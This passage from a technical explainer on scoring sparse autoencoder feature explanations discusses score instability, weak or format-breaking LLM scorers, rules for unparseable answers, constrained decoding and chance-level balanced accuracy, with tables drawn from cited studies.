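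The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, where 1 means perfectly stable scores. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

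Van der Ben and colleagues treat values under 0.5 as poor. By that standard, no test is reliable when the corpus or the draw of examples changes. Rewording does little harm to simulation and detection, and changing the explainer does more, but less than changing the corpus or the draw. A low value for the corpus can be legitimate, since a feature may behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. That explanation hardly applies to the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, yet the instability persists between them. The draw of examples should not affect the results at all.

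A fixed scorer can still contribute to these low values. Under the shrinkage model, a weak scorer multiplies the variance between features by $k^2$, while the noise from the choice of passages remains. Suppose that features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each feature is tested on ten passages of each kind, as in this study's detection test. Retesting the features on fresh passages would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.71 if $k$ is 0.9, and about 0.07 if $k$ is 0.2. Some of the instability could therefore be due to Gemini Flash, and the same features' scores might be more stable with a stronger scorer. This is especially relevant to fuzzing, where the mean scores were not far above chance.

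#### The most interpretable features

People often use the scores to select a few features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared lists of the top-scoring ones. They measured the overlap of two lists $A$ and $B$ of length $k$ (here a number of features, not the scorer's factor) by the Jaccard index, and divided it by the value expected from random lists drawn from $N$ features:

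$$\text{lift} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \bigg/ \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random lists would. For the ten best features by simulation score, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B, and the two lists usually had no features in common. For detection, the lifts were 2.09 and 0.99. Rewording the explanations gave detection a lift of about 43 on both models. On Pythia-160M, that means roughly nine of the ten features stayed on the list.

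The two explainers' top-ten lists by detection score share only one feature on Pythia-160M (a lift of 2.56) and three on Apertus-8B (a lift of 6.07). Ties may explain part of this low overlap. With ten passages of each kind and yes/no answers, detection scores move in steps of 0.05, and their standard deviation in this experiment was also about 0.05. Many features must have had the same score, so a top-ten list depends partly on how the software orders ties.

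#### A puzzle in the draws

In all five draws, one feature of Pythia-160M got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, not from changes in the explanation.

The averages suggest something more specific. Over the five draws, the mean simulation scores were:

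| Subject model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If each feature had its own random passages, chance differences would mostly average out over 150 or more features, and the five means would be close together. Instead, they differ greatly, and they rise and fall together on two unrelated models. A random seed shared by all features could cause this by picking the same positions from every feature's ranked list of passages. The simulation prompt may add to the instability because it asks for one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as predicting a value for each token. A correlation over a handful of texts would be very unstable. The result is a good reason to repeat a simulation experiment with several draws, but it is less certain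 that other pipelines would be this unstable.

#### How much of the variance comes from the SAE?

The main claim of the study is that pipeline choices account for more variance than SAE design. The appendix gives the following shares, in percent, for two of the tests:

| Source of variance | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 | 39 | 60 | 46 |
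| Draw | 50 | 47 | 20 | 17 |
| Explainer | 5 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Wording | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| SAE design | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The main text has different figures for some of these, including 59% for the draw in simulation on Pythia-160M and 11% for SAE design in detection on Apertus-8B. In both sets of figures, the largest source is the draw for simulation on Pythia-160M and the corpus for detection on Apertus-8B. The five shares for each test add up to about 100% without the variance between features, so they don't show how large any source is compared with real differences between features.

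SAE design has its largest share in detection on Apertus-8B. There, the BatchTopK design, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per token, had a mean score of 0.70, and the two other designs each had 0.62. But the explainer experiment includes a run with the same BatchTopK SAE, corpus, explainer and scorer, and its mean detection score was also 0.62. The two BatchTopK runs differed by as much as BatchTopK differed from the other designs, so its higher score is not clear evidence that the design is better. The team sampled features separately for each experiment and may have filtered them differently, which could explain the gap between the runs.

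On Pythia-160M, the SAE design with the highest score depends on the scoring method. The standard SAE is highest on simulation (0.76, against 0.68 and 0.60), the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail, is highest on detection, and BatchTopK is highest on fuzzing. The detection and fuzzing differences are no more than about 0.02. All of these scores came from the same scorer, so if two papers rank methods differently, that isn't enough to show that their scorers caused the difference.

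### Why scores from two papers can't be compared

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict a model component's output from its input. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one SAE can serve several neighbouring layers of a model. Both teams worked on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and used EleutherAI's approach to detection and fuzzing, so their SAE scores might seem directly comparable.

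| | Paulo and colleagues, transcoders | Ghilardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and explainer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Activations the SAE reproduces | Output of the MLP, one component of a layer | Residual stream, the running total that passes between layers |
| Features active per token | 32, 64 or 128 | 128 |
| SAE width on Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 12,288 |
| Training tokens per SAE | 8 billion | 1 billion |
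| Passages shown to the explainer | 40 activating | 10 activating, 10 random |
| Features scored | About 500 | 64 per SAE |

With Llama as the scorer, the SAE for Pythia-160M with 32 active features had an average fuzzing score of 0.746. If the corresponding score from Gemini were 0.70, the difference could come from a worse SAE, worse explanations, or a lower factor for Gemini on this task. Neither paper gives Gemini's factor relative to Llama's, so we can't apply the correction formula. Even with that factor, the other differences in the table would remain.

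The shrinkage formula shows how much a change of scorer would matter. In the transcoder paper, Paulo and colleagues also tested a skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output. It scored 0.864 on fuzzing, compared with 0.746 for the SAE with 32 active features. A scorer with 68% of Llama 70B's factor would lower the skip transcoder's score to 0.746. At the 77% estimated for Llama 8B, the skip transcoder would score 0.78, still above the SAE's original score. Smaller differences are easier to erase. The SAE with 64 active features scored 0.718, and a scorer with 89% of Llama 70B's factor would lower the score of the SAE with 32 to about the same level.

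In the transcoder paper, skip transcoders beat SAEs on fuzzing, detection and simulation in every reported setting, across four subject models. The same scorer graded both, so a factor that affected both equally can't explain the result. The scorer could have produced it by being consistently better at applying explanations of transcoder features, but this would have to hold for all three tasks. The comparison between SAEs with 32 and 64 active features is less consistent. Fuzzing and detection favour 32, while simulation slightly favours 64 (0.30 against 0.28), although the simulation scores cover only 50 features.

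Ghilardi and colleagues concluded that sharing an SAE between similar layers makes only a marginal difference to interpretability. Shrinkage matters more for this kind of conclusion, because a scorer with a low factor makes any two methods look alike. Detection and fuzzing scores did fall when the researchers grouped less similar layers, so Gemini could detect at least a large loss of quality. But it could still have missed a smaller loss from grouping similar layers.

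## Why do small models break the output format, and what does that do to the score?

A weak scorer gives wrong answers, and it sometimes also replies in a format that the pipeline's code can't read. The code then needs a rule for scoring the missing answers. Depending on that rule, the same replies can produce a good score, a mediocre one or one below chance.

### What the prompts ask for

In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the scorer gets five shuffled passages per call. It must return only a Python list of five 0s and 1s, such as [1,0,0,0,1], so a correct reply is eleven characters long. The explainer can write several lines, but the last one must give the explanation after the label "[interpretation]:". Both prompts include worked examples.

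In detection, the scorer decides which passages have the feature and sees no labelled tokens, but the prompt also includes an instruction to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled". Someone probably copied this from the fuzzing prompt, where the same wording makes sense. A strong model can work out the intended task from the worked examples, but a weaker one may find this harder.

Llama 70B seems to have had almost no trouble with the format. When EleutherAI measured it as a scorer in 2024, its replies, each covering five passages, averaged 11.99 tokens with a spread of 0.13. The required list takes about eleven tokens, and one more ends the reply. Even a short comment would have added several tokens, so nearly every reply must have contained only the list.

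### How replies fail

The table shows made-up replies to a batch whose correct answer is [1,0,0,0,1].

| Failure | Reply | What is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | "The first and last examples fit." | All five answers, but not by code that expects a list |
| Added commentary | The correct list, then a sentence of reasons | All five, if the code searches the reply for a list |
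| Wrong length | [1,0,0,1] | Uncertain, because any of the three 0s could be the missing one |
| Truncation | [1,0,0 | The first three answers |
| Copied example | The list from a worked example in the prompt | Nothing, although the reply parses |
| Empty answer | [] | Nothing, although the reply is valid Python |

Repairing a list of the wrong length is risky. If the scorer skips the second passage and the code adds a 0 at the end to restore the length, every answer after the first is matched to the wrong passage. A scorer that copies an example list produces no visible error. Because the passages are in random order, a scorer that always returns the same list scores 0.5 on average, like any other well-formed but uninformative answer.

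The explainer can fail in similar ways. It may leave out the label, or write the label with nothing after it. Truncation is especially damaging because the explanation, which is the part the pipeline needs, comes last. An explainer may also copy an explanation from its prompt, where one worked example ends with "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." If an empty or copied explanation reaches the scorer, a good scorer will still return a correctly formatted list. The feature then scores about 0.5 and looks uninterpretable, although the explainer never produced an explanation for it.

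### Causes

Some format failures come from a tight output limit and have little to do with the model's ability. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges of whether a solution to a question was correct. The judges had either 10 tokens for a one-word verdict or 8,192 tokens, which left room to reason first. Three of the models always reason before they answer, so they used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict and were tested only with the larger limit. With that limit, two gave a readable verdict every time and the third did so 98.3% of the time. An SAE pipeline with an output limit just large enough for a five-item list would cut the same models off before they answered, making them look incapable of the task.

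The chat template is another setting to check. Instruction-tuned models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers vary by model family. Paulo and colleagues note that their prompts need the right format for the scorer in use. With the wrong markers, a model may treat the worked examples as one long text and continue it with another example instead of answering. No failure rate seems to be available for this cause alone, but it is an obvious possible cause when a model that normally follows instructions fails on most calls.

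Asking for several answers at once adds to the risk. If a scorer skips or garbles each answer with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that a list of five contains at least one such error is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5$$

With five answers per list, an error rate of 2% per answer spoils about 10% of the lists, and a rate of 10% spoils 41%. If the code rejects the whole list, a single error also loses four good answers.

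Even with correct settings, small models often follow formatting instructions less well than larger ones, though the difference depends heavily on the model family and the task.

### Failure rates by model size

The available failure rates come from other tasks, so they can't be applied directly to SAE scoring. Laddha and colleagues' judging task is the closest to detection, since it also needs a yes/no answer. The table gives the percentage of readable verdicts and the accuracy for eight of their judges, averaged over eight datasets.

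| Judge | Readable, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Readable, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.1 | 67.9 | 95.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.0 | 43.2 | 97.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100.0 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 77.5 | 99.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 86.8 | 99.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 87.9 |
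| Phi-4 14B | 100.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 87.2 |

Only the two smallest models fail often enough to matter, and they fail on no more than 6% of calls. But this format is easy because the judge gives one verdict per call and the code tries up to six ways of finding it. The same models would probably fail more often if they had to return five answers in a strict list.

The explainer's task has a closer parallel in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues. They asked 36 models to answer questions and to finish with a line that begins "Final answer:", much as the explainer must finish with "[interpretation]:". For the Llama 3 family, unreadable answers reduced measured accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

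| Model size | Multiple choice | Finding an answer in a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.6 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| 3B | 8.5 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| 8B | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 70B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 29.0 |

These figures understate the failures of weak models, because an unreadable answer doesn't lower the score if it was wrong anyway. In the middle column, the loss shrinks steadily with size, but in mathematics the largest model does worst, with over 60% of its answers in the wrong format. Unreadable answers did not lower the score of Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model in the comparison, on the first two kinds of task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors, but that model family and task also matter a great deal.

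A benchmark for medical images gives similar exceptions. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the original parser rejected between 6.6% and 26.2% of responses on three tasks, across 18 models. A 32B model did worst on the task of measuring angles and distances, with 90.8% of its responses rejected. A large scorer can therefore still produce unreadable output, so a team has to count the failures for its own model and prompt.

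### What a missing answer is worth

Suppose that a share $u$ of the answers is unreadable, with the same share in both classes, and that the scorer is right on a share $p$ of the rest. The balanced accuracy then depends on how the code handles the failures:

$$\text{dropped: } p \qquad \text{read as "no": } (1-u)p + \tfrac{u}{2} \qquad \text{counted as wrong: } (1-u)p$$

Reading every failure as "no" gives the right answer for all the non-activating passages among them and the wrong one for all the activating passages, hence the $u/2$. With 75% accuracy on the readable answers, the three rules give:

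| Unreadable answers | Dropped | Read as "no" | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 100% | No score | 0.50 | 0 |

For example, a scorer might break the output format on 40% of passages and judge 75% of the rest correctly. If failures count as "no", it is right on 45% of the activating passages (0.6 × 0.75) and 85% of the non-activating ones (0.45 + 0.40), for an average of 0.65.

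This rule shrinks scores towards chance in the same way as ordinary scorer errors do. Its formula is equivalent to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-u)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so the failures multiply the distance from chance by $1-u$. Filling the gaps with coin flips has the same effect on average. From the score alone, nobody could tell whether the scorer misjudged the passages or failed to return readable lists.

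The median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 with Llama 70B as the scorer to 0.70 with Llama 8B. Unreadable answers could explain the whole drop. A failure rate of 8% would be enough if the code counted those answers as wrong, or 23% if it read them as "no". But Llama 3.1 8B gave readable verdicts on almost every call in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, so poorer judgement more likely explains most of the drop. Only the failure rate on the fuzzing prompt itself could confirm this.

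#### Scores below chance

Counting failures as wrong is the only one of the three rules that pulls scores towards 0. If a scorer gets 75% of its readable answers right, its score drops below 0.5 once more than a third of all its answers are unreadable. Random guessing with readable answers would still score 0.5, so an average clearly below 0.5 over many features is probably caused by a parsing fault or swapped labels. A low score on a single feature is less informative, because noise or a misleading explanation can also push it below chance. For example, a misleading explanation gave Paulo and colleagues' feature for linking verbs a detection score of 0.43.

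When the classes are unequal, plain accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model broke the output format. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy in the judging tests was 43.2% with unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, and leaving them out would raise it only to 45.9%. The solutions it judged came from two models that solve 95% and 82% of the problems in one of the datasets. When most solutions are correct, a judge that leans towards "incorrect" can easily fall below 50%.

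Plain accuracy can also hide a parsing fault. Answering "no" every time scores 0.71 on SAEBench's mix of windows, so a pipeline that counts unreadable answers as "no" would appear to work fairly well even if every answer were unreadable.

### When failures are not random

Laboratory examples with random failures are simpler than real data. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. For 30 of them, the code couldn't extract ten clear verdicts. With a pass mark of five items, the judge's pass/fail decisions had the following accuracy:

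| Handling of the 30 failures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.928 |
| Read as a fail | 0.852 |
| Counted as wrong | 0.795 |

The judge gave a readable score for 180 of 210 answers, and 167 of those scores were right. Dropping the other 30 answers gives an accuracy of 0.93, and counting them as judge errors gives 0.80. Reading them as fails gives 0.85, because 12 of them deserved to fail. The choice of rule therefore changes the accuracy by up to 0.13, even though the judge's replies are the same.

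All 30 failures came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those three each lost all 14 answers. Zhu did not release the raw replies, so the cause could be truncation, formatting or refusal. In an earlier pilot, Zhu dropped another model because it refused 17 of 40 calls, so refusal is plausible with this kind of material.

SAE features could produce the same clustering. An explanation about programming syntax might lead the scorer to quote code with square brackets, and software that looks for the first bracketed list would fail on batch after batch for that feature. If the pipeline drops failures, the feature disappears from the average. Suppose that 80 features have a mean score of 0.75, and that 20 others would have averaged 0.60 but the scorer never returns a readable list for them. The reported mean is 0.75 instead of 0.72, an error of 0.03, which is as large as the difference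 Paulo and colleagues found between a 16,000-feature SAE and one eight times as wide.

#### Choosing a rule

How to score a badly formatted output should depend on which model the score is meant to grade. The UK's AI Security Institute makes this distinction in Inspect, its software for testing language models. Under the institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect marks an answer incorrect if the model under test leaves out the required answer pattern, but if a grading model returns something unreadable, Inspect leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average.

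In automated interpretability, the scorer is a grader, so dropping its unreadable answers is reasonable if they are few and evenly spread. In a comparison of explainers, however, a missing explanation is a failure of the model being tested, and dropping the feature would reward an explainer for failing on hard cases. Giving the feature the chance score of 0.5 would be fairer. In a comparison of SAEs, the explainer is only part of the measurement method, so it makes more sense to run it again.

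Whatever the rule for handling failures, readers can use the failure rate to work out how much it could have changed the score. Counting all failures as wrong gives the lowest possible score, and counting them all as right gives the highest. If 40% of answers are missing and the rest are 75% accurate, the range is 0.45 to 0.85, which is too wide to be useful. With 5% missing, it is only 0.71 to 0.76.

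For the scores that Paulo and colleagues published, the rule for handling failures depends on the version of their software library, delphi. According to the library's package page, the paper's experiments used an older branch of the code and the main branch has kept changing, so the older branch is the place to check the rule. In their control with random explanations, the 70B scorer had a median of 0.51 on both tests. If 20% of its answers had failed and been counted as wrong, that median would have been about 0.40, so either failures were rare or the code didn't count them as wrong. Dropping failures or reading them as "no" would have left a chance-level score at about 0.5, however many there were.

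### Remedies and their costs

#### Constrained decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the required format and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

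For a list of five answers, the brackets and commas are fixed and the model chooses only 0 or 1 at each of the five positions, so every completed reply parses and has the right length.

One drawback of forcing a model to follow a format is that it can slow scoring. EleutherAI used a tool called Outlines to make its simulator return valid JSON, a standard data format, and blamed the tool for slow simulation. Simulation took 74 seconds for five examples, compared with 4 seconds for detection or fuzzing. But the simulator also wrote over 100 times as many tokens, so we can't tell from these times how much the constraint itself added. For a reply of a dozen tokens, the extra time should be small.

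Forcing a model to follow a structured format may also make its answers worse. Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, reports on its blog that structured formats reduced the quality of models' reasoning, especially for weaker models. This is thin evidence from a vendor, and the effect would matter less for detection, where the prompt leaves no room for reasoning. If a scorer does need to reason, a pipeline can let it write freely first and constrain only the final list.

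Constrained decoding also hides failures. A model that would have refused, or continued the worked examples, has to produce a digit instead, and that digit may be meaningless. It is worth running a sample of calls without the constraint to see how often the model gets the format right.

#### Reading token probabilities

The code can also skip the written answer and compare the probabilities of "1" and "0" at the point where the answer should come:

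$$s = \frac{p(1)}{p(1) + p(0)}$$

The scorer's token probabilities give a degree of confidence for each passage, which AUROC can use. Paulo and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the scorer's certainty, and think this could improve detection and fuzzing.

The method requires output token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It can also mislead when the model was going to write something other than 0 or 1. If $p(1)$ is 0.002 and $p(0)$ is 0.001, the confidence is 0.67, although the model had a 99.7% chance of starting with another token. Recording $p(1) + p(0)$ along with the confidence makes such cases easy to find.

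#### One passage per call

If the scorer is given one passage at a time, it can't return a list of the wrong length, and a failure loses one answer instead of five. But the instructions and worked examples must then be sent with every passage. By the token counts that Paulo and colleagues give for detection, the input for 100 passages would rise from 17,000 tokens to about 65,000. About 60,000 of those would be repeated text, which many systems can store and reuse at a lower price.

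The change may also affect the scores. A scorer given five passages at once can compare them and pick the ones that fit best, which it can't do when given one at a time. Scores from the two set-ups therefore shouldn't be compared with each other.

#### Retries and second readers

If each call fails 40% of the time and failures are independent, two retries reduce the unreadable share to 6.4% and raise the average number of calls to 1.56. But a model that always picks its most probable token will usually repeat the same failure, so a retry needs some randomness or a different prompt. Even then, retries may not help much when failures cluster on particular features. If something about a feature's explanation causes the failure, the third attempt is likely to fail too.

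A second language model can instead search the original reply for an answer. MedVision did this for all of its responses, and the share with a usable answer rose from 77.0% to 89.7% on tumour and lesion measurements and from 73.8% to 90.1% on angles and distances. The second model recovered more than half of the rejected responses on each task. But it adds to the cost, and someone has to check that its answers come from the original reply.

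### Readable answers can still be wrong

These remedies don't improve a scorer's judgement. In the 10-token tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 both gave readable verdicts on more than 99.9% of calls, but Qwen2.5 7B was 77.5% accurate and Phi-4 was 89.6% accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to judge whether an answer matched a reference, using a simple "True" or "False" format. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the 14B model agreed with the reference labels 98.6% of the time and the 0.6B model only 50.2%.

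A judge may also do well on most text but badly on some kinds. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judgements with human ones on code comments in five languages. Language-model judges came closest to the human annotators, but they did not reliably detect language-related and semantic errors. Scorers could have similar trouble with features that respond to Greek or Polish text, even if every list they return is valid.

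The most direct test of what recovered answers are worth comes from Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*. They tested about 120 models on facts about English and Kiswahili that matter for teaching children to read. When their code couldn't read a multiple-choice answer, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for the chosen letter in the reply. Their results before and after this step show how many of the recovered answers were correct. For English:

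| Model | Recovered answers | Correct among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 34 | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 6 | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 15 | 53.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 1 | 27.3% | 27.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave far more unreadable answers than Llama 3.2 1B, but every one contained the right letter, so its problem was one of format. Qwen3 1.7B was right on only 38% of its recovered answers, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options and well below its 54% on the answers that parsed normally. Its format seems to have broken down mostly on questions it couldn't answer. Dropping the unreadable answers had therefore inflated this small model's accuracy by almost five points.

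## Why can a scorer that answers in the right format still be at chance?

A scorer's balanced accuracy is at chance (0.5) whenever it answers "yes" to the same share of activating and non-activating passages, no matter how often it answers "yes" overall. Scorers with very different faults can therefore all score 0.5.

### What the confusion table shows

A confusion table counts the scorer's answers separately for activating and non-activating passages. In its 2024 detection test, EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature. The table shows how five made-up scorers would do on that mix. The counts for the last three are averages.

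| What the scorer does | Activating: yes / no | Non-activating: yes / no | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Always answers "no" | 0 / 50 | 0 / 20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Returns [1,0,0,0,1] for every batch | 20 / 30 | 8 / 12 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the explanation and accepts long sentences | 30 / 20 | 12 / 8 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
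| Cannot do the task and guesses | 25 / 25 | 10 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always answering "yes" gives 71% plain accuracy because 50 of the 70 passages are activating. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy to correct for this imbalance.

The easiest failure to recognise is a scorer that gives the same answer every time. A milder bias may come from the prompt. The fuzzing prompt tells the scorer to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation, so a scorer that applies this rule strictly will often answer "no".

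A scorer that answers by item position has the same confusion table as one that guesses and prefers "no". The pattern appears only when someone sorts the answers by their position in the batch. Here, positions one and five always get a "yes". If the pipeline didn't shuffle the passages and the activating ones always came first, a scorer that always answered "yes" to the first few could do well without reading them.

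When the scorer ignores the explanation, the table for a single feature can show almost any pattern. Suppose the scorer accepts any technical-looking text. For a feature that responds to source code, it might accept 90% of the activating passages and 30% of the others, for a score of 0.80. For a feature that responds to recipes, it might accept none of the activating passages and 30% of the others, for a score of 0.35. Over many features, such scores can average close to 0.5, but the average can also be above chance. The clearest sign that the scorer ignores the explanation is that its answers stay the same when it gets a different one.

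A scorer that can't do the task may still change its answers in response to the explanation, but those answers don't match the feature's activity. They may look like guesses, or the scorer may accept nearly every example because it can't find a reason to reject it.

The spread of scores across features also helps separate these cases. A scorer that always gives the same answer gets exactly 0.5 on every feature. A guesser's scores vary only by sampling error. If the spread is wider than that, the scorer is responding to something that differs between the activating and non-activating passages, even if the average is 0.5.

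### How wide the spread is at chance

Suppose that a scorer answers "yes" to a share $y_+$ of $n_+$ activating passages and a share $y_-$ of $n_-$ non-activating ones. If its answers are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y_+(1-y_+)}{n_+} + \frac{y_-(1-y_-)}{n_-}}$$

For a scorer that flips a fair coin, both shares are 0.5, and the formula gives approximately:

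| Activating + non-activating | Standard error | Middle half of scores | Top 5% of scores begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.112 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.68 |
| 50 + 20 | 0.066 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.61 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.035 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.56 |

Paulo and colleagues tested 100 passages of each kind. With random explanations, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.45 to 0.57 for fuzzing and from 0.45 to 0.58 for detection, around medians of 0.51. Coin flips would have produced a range of about 0.48 to 0.52. The observed spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, which coin flips would produce with only 16 passages of each kind.

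Neither the batches of five nor a general preference for "no" explains the extra spread. If the scorer gave all five passages in a batch the same randomly chosen answer, the standard error would still be about 0.035, because each shuffled batch contains a random mix of both kinds of passage. A scorer that accepts only 10% of passages has a standard error of 0.021, so its scores should vary less than a coin-flipper's.

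A more likely reason is that a random explanation can fit some of the passages. Suppose a feature responds to source code but is given another feature's explanation, about prepositions. A scorer that applies the explanation correctly might find the described pattern in 60% of ordinary passages but only 30% of the code, and would score 0.35. If the feature responds to storytelling instead, the same scorer might find the pattern in 80% of the activating passages and would score 0.60.

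Embedding scoring, which only measures similarity and involves no guessing, supports this account. With random explanations, the middle half of its AUROC scores still ran from 0.44 to 0.57. If the ranking were unrelated to which passages were activating, the range would be about 0.47 to 0.53. The extra spread must come largely from how the explanations happen to match the passages, and the same is probably true for the Llama scorer.

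#### Calling one feature "at chance"

Comparing a feature's score with coin flipping will too often lead someone to conclude that its explanation works. With 100 passages of each kind, coin flipping scores 0.56 or higher only about 5% of the time. But if the scores from random explanations are roughly normally distributed, nearly 30% of them reach 0.56 on fuzzing, and the top 5% start at about 0.66.

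The linking-verb feature's detection score of 0.43 doesn't show that its explanation was more misleading than a random one. The score is two standard errors below 0.5 by the coin-flipping formula, but about a fifth of random explanations would score even lower.

Averages are easier to interpret. Over 500 features, the median for random explanations has a standard error of about 0.005, so even small differences from it are meaningful. Paulo and colleagues also explained and scored the features of an untrained SAE with random weights. The medians were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. A method that averages 0.55 therefore does better than random explanations, but no better than explanations of an untrained SAE's features.

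### Large models can score near chance too

Large scorers can also produce scores near 0.5. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.81 for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.55 for the same model's neurons. They counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The scorer was clearly capable of fuzzing, so the neurons and their explanations are the more likely cause of the low score.

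In other cases, the fuzzing test itself seems to have been too hard for a large scorer. In 2024, EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B to score 70 activating passages per feature, with the right tokens marked in 50 of them and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other 20. EleutherAI reported that fuzzing and detection largely agreed on the correctly marked passages, but that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples".

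This test is hard because the wrongly marked passages still have the right content. For example, the sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski might have "Rob" and "boss" marked instead of "tight end". The explanation still fits the sentence, so the scorer has to notice that it doesn't fit the marked words. If a scorer accepts 90% of passages regardless of the marks, it correctly judges 45 of the 50 correctly marked passages and 2 of the 20 wrongly marked ones. Its plain accuracy is 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50, which is chance.

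Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar weakness with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Its mean fuzzing AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53 on Apertus-8B and 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia-160M. The same scorer averaged 0.60 to 0.70 on detection, so the explanations did contain usable information.

The narrow spread of these scores suggests that the scorer gave nearly every passage the same answer. Individual fuzzing scores move in steps of 0.05, which fits a test with ten correctly and ten wrongly marked passages. On such a test, the scores of a scorer that flipped a coin for each passage would have a standard deviation of 0.112. In the experiment on random draws, the standard deviation on Apertus-8B was only 0.036 to 0.039. By the formula above, a scorer that gave the same answer to about 97% of passages would produce this spread.

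The published examples show the same pattern. They contain 31 fuzzing scores from seven features: 10 at 0.50, 19 at 0.55 and two at 0.60. Random guessing would score below 0.50 about 41% of the time, but none of these scores is that low. A scorer gets 0.55 if it accepts everything except one wrongly marked passage, or if it rejects everything except one correctly marked passage. Without the confusion tables, we can't tell which answer Gemini Flash preferred. A parsing fault could also be responsible, if the code filled in missing answers with the same value.

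This evidence comes from hand-picked examples and from only some of the experiments. When the team varied the corpus or the wording, the fuzzing scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, close to what coin flipping would produce. In the corpus experiment, and possibly in others, some features had fewer than ten activating passages, which makes scores noisier.

### Why did fuzzing reach 0.76 elsewhere?

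Paulo and colleagues' default pipeline has a median fuzzing score of 0.76. The formulas don't explain the gap, because AUROC on bare yes/no answers equals balanced accuracy. But the two set-ups differ in many other ways:

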